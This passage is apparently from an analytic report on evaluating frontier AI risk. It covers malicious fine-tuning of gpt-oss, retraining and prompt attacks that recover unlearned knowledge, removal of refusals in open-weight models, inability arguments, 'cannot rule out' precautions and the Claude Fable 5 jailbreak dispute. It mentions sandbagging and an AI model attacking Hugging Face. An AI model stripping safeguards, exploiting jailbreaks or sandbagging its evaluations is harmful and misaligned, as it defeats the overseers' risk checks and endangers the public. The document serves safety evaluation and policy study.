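where $\alpha$ allows for the fact that attempts resemble one another. When $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. From their fitted curve, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set.

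Whether needing 367 attempts would stop an attacker depends on the target. An attacker who uses their own computers to search public code for weaknesses can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but one attacking a live system would probably set off an alarm. The estimate is also an extrapolation, which the researchers call naive.

### From "below o3" to "below High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area even after this training. The reasoning can be set out in four steps:

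1. The retrained gpt-oss is at least as capable as any version the assumed attacker could make.
2. The retrained gpt-oss scores below o3.
3. o3 is below High.
4. So gpt-oss is below High, even after this attacker has retrained it.

Of these, the comparison with o3 has the most direct evidence, but the margin is small. Some of the confidence intervals are several points wide, so a 3-point gap in cybersecurity could be due to chance. Both models scored zero on the simulated networks, so that test can't separate them. In biology, gpt-oss's one-point lead on Tacit Knowledge is probably noise too, because o3 scored higher on that test in the model card, which used the release version.

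SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. According to Wallace and colleagues, the retrained versions did about as well as o3 on average. The model card, however, reports that SecureBio's wider evaluation found gpt-oss still below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Treating the two models as roughly level in biology is therefore safer. The conclusion then holds only if o3 is clearly below the threshold.

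o3 may not have been far below the High threshold. METR, which reviewed the study's methods, describes it as close. In an earlier evaluation, o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in procedures, so the judgement about biology depended heavily on this one test. OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about what the test's higher expert score, 54 percent, means. The model card calls it the experts' consensus score, while the study calls it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

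Most of the biology tests are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They measure steps that OpenAI expects to be difficult for an attacker, and a model could fail them while helping in some way that nobody tested. But failing is still informative if the attacker needs the tested skill. For example, if a novice can't succeed without someone to correct their laboratory mistakes, a model that corrects them poorly won't be enough. Training on tasks similar to the tests could also raise the scores more than it raises the model's real usefulness, which would make the estimate too high and therefore more cautious.

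The claim that no attacker could do better than OpenAI is harder to check. OpenAI almost certainly had better training software than the attacker it assumed, but not necessarily better data. Its cybersecurity training included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools it gave the model were simple. It also didn't try putting back the hazardous biology documents it had filtered out before training. A government laboratory with its own specialists might do better in all three respects, and it isn't the kind of attacker OpenAI assumed.

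OpenAI's test also doesn't cover well-meaning people who improve the model for everyone. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights, so a modest budget would achieve more than it did in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI tested the model with the methods of mid-2025, but people can keep the weights indefinitely and could apply better methods later. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode when the attacker continues training. An evaluator who stops training early may therefore underestimate the most the model can do.

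*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai improved the coding and agent skills of GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, solely by further training. The resulting model, GLM-5.3, was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that Z.ai held back its weights for safety testing. Z.ai may have used far more resources than an attacker would have, but its results show that further training doesn't always produce as small a gain in cybersecurity as OpenAI found.

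### Comparing gpt-oss with other open models

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the dangerous capabilities that people could already download. The researchers compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, the leading open-weight models of the time. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests the lead was small or within the noise. On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the retrained and the original gpt-oss did significantly better than all three. Without retraining or browsing, gpt-oss had at least one rival at or near its level on most tests.

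This comparison wasn't like for like, because OpenAI didn't retrain the other models or give them the same tools. It used jailbreaks to get past their refusals where necessary, so it may have measured much of what they knew. But malicious fine-tuning would probably have raised their scores further. The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which supports OpenAI's view that it added little.

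The result also depended on when the comparison was made. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with the DeepSeek model, and Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the work was in progress. In SecureBio's tests, which finished before those two releases, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above the DeepSeek model with browsing. After including the two newer models, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

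Small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous trend. If ten companies in turn each release a model 2 points better than the last, each can correctly say that it added little, but together they have raised the level by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, a conclusion that covers only the added risk.

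### What METR could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR alone made 17, including 6 that it considered highly urgent. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 as adopted, although the figures in METR's table add up to 8.

Some of the changes strengthened the upper estimate. METR asked OpenAI to train the model on tasks more like ProtocolQA, since that test was so important, and OpenAI added a set of laboratory procedures with deliberate errors. OpenAI also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had made the models look too capable, and reported failures caused by refusals separately from other failures. It declined a recommendation to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation, because it had tried something similar in some of them and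 expected little further gain.

METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI described a "holistic process" in which it considers test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outside readers can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not whether either model was below High.

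The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall capability or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. METR reports that the approval did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI required it to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. The review is good evidence that competent outsiders examined and improved the elicitation, but it isn't an independent assessment of the risk.

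### Does retraining predict what prompts could do?

Few attackers can retrain a hosted model, but a retraining test of such a model could still be useful if it reliably elicited at least as much capability as any prompt would. The evaluator's estimate would then cover prompts nobody has tried.

Che and colleagues tested this idea with 65 models, all made from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of potentially dangerous biology, saved eight versions of the model from each, and added one model from an earlier study. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five searched for effective prompts, and six altered the model's weights or its internal activity.

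The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the suppressed biology, where guessing would score about 25 percent. It covers the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that altered the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
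| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Brief retraining recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method that left the model useful. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood retraining much better, but models made with it often had trouble writing fluently, so their resistance is of little use.

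The better of two types of retraining did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then provided a prompt attack that only the researchers on its own staff knew. Retraining matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65. An evaluator can therefore use retraining as a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but it isn't a guaranteed upper bound. On the original Llama 3, the best prompt attack scored 4 points higher than any alteration to the model.

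One line in the full text states that retraining can over-estimate a model's *robustness* to new prompt attacks, which is backwards. Retraining usually recovers more than prompts do, so it over-estimates how *vulnerable* the model is to these attacks and under-estimates its robustness. The final abstract, which describes "conservative estimates" of how well untried prompt attacks will succeed, is consistent with the results.

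A cautious estimate can be inaccurate. For Representation Rerouting, the estimate from altering the model was 66 percent, but the best prompt attack reached only 28 percent, barely above guessing. Someone who judged a hosted model by the higher figure might dismiss a fix that held up well against all five prompt attacks. For an open-weight model, relying on the lower figure would badly underestimate the danger.

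Milder changes were better than retraining on the dangerous subject at predicting which models would be weaker against prompts. Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, and retraining on harmless text both gave results that correlated with the success of prompt attacks, including the private one. When the researchers predicted the success of the worst prompt attack from four other attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the four could include alterations to the model. This raised the share of variation explained from about 59 to 69 percent.

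These results come from variants of one small model, and the versions saved from each method resemble one another, so the 65 models provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated ones would. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. Retraining again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

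### The gap between guarded and unguarded models

A simpler test removes a model's safeguards without trying to teach it anything. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with half a billion to 405 billion parameters. They call the difference between the guarded and unguarded versions the *safety gap*.

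They measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests and, separately, how accurately it answered harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. They then multiplied the two:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}.$$

The original Llama models generally complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95 percent, while accuracy hardly changed. The safeguards had mostly made the models less willing to answer, without removing their knowledge.

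The gap grew with model size. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest. If the largest complies with 5 percent of requests, its effective capability is 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. At 95 percent compliance, it would be about 0.81. Effective capability stayed below 0.05 at every size for most of the guarded models, so testing only the released versions would have missed almost all of the growing danger. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because it complied much more often even with its safeguards in place.

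The measure is rough. A model that knew nothing but always complied would still score about 0.25 by guessing. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model answers dangerous open-ended questions as accurately as harmless multiple-choice ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the danger. Removing safeguards can also leave the attacker with a worse model. Retraining usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. Another method caused almost no loss.

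This test adds no new skills to the model, so it is closer to an estimate from below than OpenAI's study was. It shows what someone could get from the model after cheaply removing its refusals. An attacker who also trained the model in biology might get more.

### Open-weight models in 2026

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests beyond chatbots, using adversarial fine-tuning to test the safeguards of an open-weight model for genetic sequences. Several evaluations of the general-purpose models of 2026 provide part of what an estimate from above would need.

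*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI rated its cybersecurity skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released in February. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping users develop software exploits.

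The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity benchmark. An evaluator can therefore skip the first half of malicious fine-tuning for GLM-5.2 on such tasks, since there are few refusals to remove. An ordinary test measures roughly what a helpful-only version would do. The evaluator would still need to find out how much further training would add, and Z.ai's own work on GLM-5.3 suggests that it can add a lot in cybersecurity.

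A risk rating that is acceptable for a hosted model may not be acceptable for an open one. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* judged that the hosted Muse Spark would probably count as "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, but that the risk remaining after safeguards was acceptable. If Meta published the model's weights, the rating before safeguards would be the relevant one, and malicious fine-tuning might raise it further. Meta did publish the weights of the smaller Muse Glimmer, and the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate at most.

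Some terrorism researchers want developers to test how well guardrails resist removal before releasing any weights. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reports a pilot test of models with their guardrails still in place. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity. The article argues that guardrails can probably be removed from any open-weight model. If so, a test of resistance mainly shows how much time and money removal takes. A developer would still need something like OpenAI's study to learn how much harm the model could do afterwards.

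## Deciding when the capability cannot be pinned down

Testing gives an evaluator a lower bound on a model's capability, and malicious fine-tuning may give a working upper bound. The developer also needs a *danger threshold*, the level of capability at which the model would require stronger safeguards. If the upper bound is below the threshold, the developer can do without stronger safeguards, and if the lower bound is above it, the model clearly needs them. Often the threshold falls between the two bounds. Suppose a model scores 50 out of 100 in tests, the evaluators believe no realistic attacker could get more than 80 from it, and its help becomes dangerous at 70. These results don't show whether the model's capability is above or below 70.

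More testing can narrow the range of capability estimates, but according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. A developer therefore needs a rule for what to do in the meantime.

### Rules for acting in the meantime

A developer can act when a model reaches an *alert level*, a test score set below the danger threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI sets such levels in advance for its automated tests and calls them "indicative thresholds". When a model reaches one, the company may order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts, before deciding whether the model has crossed the danger threshold. OpenAI acts early because it regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than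 a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. It also promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a danger threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

An alert level helps only if somebody tests the model before it passes the danger threshold, so a developer can retest at fixed steps, such as each time the computing used in training doubles. Longer steps need a lower alert level, because capability can rise further between tests. Steps measured in training miss later improvements from new tools. OpenAI's framework partly covers these improvements by requiring a new assessment after certain changes, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

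With an *inability argument*, the evaluator tries to show that the model is below the threshold. The evaluator usually does this by finding an easier task that an attacker would have to complete and showing that the model can't help enough with it.

If a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it can treat the threshold as crossed until it has good evidence that the model is below it. Under this "cannot rule out" rule, the developer adds safeguards without waiting for evidence of danger.

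### How an inability argument works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers use safety cases in aviation and nuclear energy. The simplest type for AI is the inability argument, whose central claim is that the system is "not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to" (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

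Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. It has roughly these steps:

1. List the ways in which someone could use the model to cause unacceptable harm, and pick the easiest. In their example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, working as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would.
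2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the skills this attack needs, such as capture-the-flag challenges in finding flaws and in exploiting them.
3. Measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on these tasks with only an internet search, and set the pass mark accordingly.
4. Test the model, with elicitation as thorough as the assumed attacker could manage, and show that it stays below the mark.
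5. Conclude that the model can't enable the easiest attack, and so probably can't enable harder ones.

The conclusion holds only if the attack requires the tested skill. If an attacker can buy a working exploit, a model's failure to write one offers little protection. The last step also assumes that tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for models as for people, which isn't always true.

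Goemans and colleagues list several other ways for the argument to fail. Evaluators may elicit too little of the model's capability, especially if a government attacker has a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. The model may be sandbagging. A developer eager to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. Some attack methods are secret, so the list in the first step may leave out the one that matters. Nobody can list entirely new types of attack, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch them. That may be too slow, and a developer who discovers a problem can't withdraw an open-weight model.

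The template treats each claim as true or false, although its authors suggest giving each a probability in future. If an inability argument needs five independent claims and the evaluator is 90 percent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds to compensate for imperfect elicitation. Such thresholds make it more likely that the model is as weak as the argument requires, but they can't make up for an attack missing from the list.

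Developers relied on such arguments for years. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations, but it expected that it would soon be unable to rely on those limitations.

### Choosing a margin

An evaluator can choose the size of a margin from past elicitation gaps. Suppose a developer considers a score of 70 dangerous. A year after releasing each of its last five models, it retested them with the best methods then available, and their scores rose by 3, 5, 6, 8 and 15 points. The test has a margin of error of 4 points, and a model still in training could gain 6 points before the next test. With $T$ for the danger threshold, $g$ for the elicitation gap, $s$ for the margin of error and $r$ for the rise between tests,

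$$\text{alert level} = T - g - s - r.$$

With the median gap of 6 points, the alert level is 70 − 6 − 4 − 6 = 54. With the largest gap, 15 points, it is 45. A model that scores 50 would prompt deeper testing or stronger safeguards at an alert level of 45, but not at 54.

If the next model resembles the previous five, its gap has a one in two chance of exceeding their median and a one in six chance of exceeding their largest, because each of the six models is equally likely to have the biggest gap. Even the cautious allowance will sometimes be too small. The chance of missing a danger is below one in six, since the model would also have to score close to the alert level and use up the allowances for error and growth. But five models are a small sample, and a new type of model may have a much larger gap. A developer who plans to publish the weights should allow more, because attackers can then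 retrain the model.

Better elicitation can shrink the margin. Suppose the developer finishes training the model that scored 50, and evaluators then spend a month on it with fine-tuning and better tools, raising its score to 58. If nobody has ever added more than 5 points after work this thorough, the highest plausible score is 58 + 5 + 4 = 67, and the developer can reasonably treat the model as below 70. If the score had risen to 63 instead, the highest plausible score would be 72, and the developer couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous. A developer who accepts the cautious rule can therefore sometimes avoid the need for stronger safeguards by testing more thoroughly.

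### The "cannot rule out" rule in use

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model would reach one of these thresholds if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in making, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards both for a model that reached this threshold and for one that it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it.

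An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold for Anthropic to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded only that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", not that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. "We want to bias towards caution," Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

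The rule did not apply to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the same generation, which improved less and which Anthropic judged did not approach the threshold. Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. Its *Frontier Red Team* later gave a slightly different reason for applying the rule to Opus 4, which was that the company could "no longer confidently rule out" such help. The word "confidently" matters because no test can rule out a capability completely. Anthropic has since replaced the policy it applied in 2025 with version 3.0.

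OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for the user, as High in biology. That rating requires that a system give novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, so the bar doesn't rise as other AI models improve. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice this much, but applied the rating as a precaution.

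In February 2026 OpenAI took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had reported in December that the company was already planning "as though each new model could reach 'high'" in this area. On a capture-the-flag test, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76 percent in November. When scores can rise by 49 points in three months, an alert level set a few points below the threshold gives almost no warning.

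The rule's biggest test so far was Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High, if without human guidance it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new types of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classed the model as Critical.

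OpenAI acted on the preliminary finding. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt dangerous actions, including during training. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The rule had brought in tighter controls 25 days before OpenAI reached a firm conclusion. This case shows that the phrase can describe a real and dangerous capability, but not how often such suspicions are right.

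### What a trial that finds no effect can rule out

Tests of a model alone can't show how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Goemans and colleagues warn that the lack of reliable data on this help, known as *uplift*, weakens inability arguments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of uplift. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

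The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent.

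The interval is so wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but only 6.6 percent of people succeeded without AI. At that rate, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise to about 12 percent.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this type 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the same method gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. The cell culture task was completed by 69 percent of the people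 with AI and 55 percent of the others.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not increase success fivefold for users like these, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Whether the models fell short of being dangerous therefore depends on where a developer sets the threshold. The participants had access to Claude Opus 4, so the trial bears directly on Anthropic's decision. It shows neither that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold nor that the precaution was unnecessary, partly because "significantly assist" isn't defined numerically.

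The upper limit also applies only to what novices got from the models, which may be much less than the models could provide. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to it never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since users, models and the tools around them will improve. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

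### What precaution costs

The "cannot rule out" rule can restrict useful work on a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Anthropic accepted that its new classifiers would block some legitimate requests. At OpenAI, much of the burden fell on the company's own research. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 18 August, work on Astra was still waiting to move to the stricter security setup and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Not all of this disruption was due to the rule, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which another of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing needs. Delays can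 also harm security, because defenders could use the same model to find and repair flaws.

One reply is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is over the threshold, $H$ the expected harm that safeguards would then prevent, and $K$ the cost of the safeguards. The precaution is worthwhile when

$$p \times H > K.$$

If $H$ is 100 times $K$, a probability just above 1 percent is enough. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a small probability of such harm can justify considerable expense.

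A weakness in the companies' rule is that "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a minimum value of $p$, and neither Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4 nor OpenAI's August announcement about Astra gave one. One company could use the phrase for a 2 percent chance and another for a 40 percent chance. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. Even a rough range would help outsiders judge whether a restriction is proportionate.

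Developers can also limit the burden of their precautions. Anthropic initially applied its classifiers only to biological weapons, and it exempts vetted organisations from some of the blocking. It also reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. Lifting a precaution may still be hard, because the developer needs convincing evidence that the model is below the threshold, and the most that anyone could get from the same weights tends to rise as elicitation methods improve.

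### Who sets the threshold

A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them when they become inconvenient. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had once said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. In April 2025 the company changed this to allow the release of models rated High if they had adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets three conditions for relaxing them, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. The company would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

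Developers can change the required safeguards as well as the thresholds. On 14 May 2025, in the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. The earlier version of the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision.

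Some revision is reasonable, because companies wrote these policies before they had models near the thresholds. Publishing the text at least lets outsiders notice changes. OpenAI's August 2026 definition of Critical cyber capability matched the April 2025 version almost word for word, so the company did not move this threshold when a model approached it.

OpenAI's plan for what to do next was less settled. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the framework for leaving those safeguards undefined. OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August.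 It had paused only some of its work on Astra. The requirement to halt did not strictly apply until 1 September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, described the safeguards it would require. OpenAI may therefore have complied with the framework, but nobody could have used the 2025 version to check whether the new safeguards were adequate.

Outside scrutiny has increased since then. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. With that remit, they may have little say over where OpenAI sets its thresholds.

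At the end of the month, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that OpenAI had called on leading developers to adopt shared capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The proposal mainly concerns control of AI systems more intelligent than people, but it could also apply to misuse. If every leading developer followed it, OpenAI would have much less reason to use the exception for a competitor's poorly protected model.

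## Rating a reported jailbreak: the Claude Fable 5 case

Capability thresholds apply to a whole model. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer, and possibly a government, also has to judge how much that one technique matters. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed sharply about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Much of the dispute was about whether to compare the jailbreak with everything the model could do without safeguards, which made it look alarming, or with what other models could already do, which made it look minor.

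### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted senior officials on Thursday 11 June. The next day the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals either model. The order covered foreigners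 living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government relaxed the order on 26 June by approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department to deploy the models with new guardrails and classifiers. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

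### What the fix changed

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Anthropic's account describes no change to the weights. The new classifier is separate from the model, so it did not change the most the model can do. This is unusually easy to see here because Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

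The 99 percent figure applies to the technique Amazon reported and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other ways of getting the same help. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the figure, but Anthropic reports only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers both versions, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

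The user may still get the answer after the fix, because Anthropic passes requests that Fable 5 blocks to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, though its safeguards may stop it from doing so for a user. This arrangement makes more sense if Anthropic's aim is to withhold what Fable 5 can do and weaker models can't, rather than to keep those particular answers secret.

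### Was the government's response proportionate?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got Fable 5 to answer requests that are probably innocent but that it normally blocks as a safety margin. Anthropic officials had argued this to the administration in June, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

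Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She is an outside expert, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

The government has given a less detailed public account. CyberScoop reports that the administration was alarmed by Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5's cybersecurity capabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government imposed the controls. Anthropic describes a quick fix but doesn't say whether anyone had asked for one before 12 June. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the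 Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His wording suggests that officials wanted to examine the model for themselves before the public used it again.

Officials had some reason to be cautious even if the vulnerabilities in the report were ordinary. Anthropic described the model behind Fable 5's safeguards as the most capable hacking model in existence, and within three days of its release an outside team had got past those safeguards in one place. Officials could not tell from a few examples whether the same technique would work for something much worse. Developers reason the same way when they restrict a model because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Anthropic also acknowledges that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

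Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought well of the original safeguards. FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but they were run after the fix. The order was also poorly matched to the problem. It took Mythos 5 away from defenders, although a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards gave no new reason to distrust the partners who already had the less restricted version. A temporary restriction on Fable 5 alone would have been easier to justify.

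### What a comparison with weaker models can show

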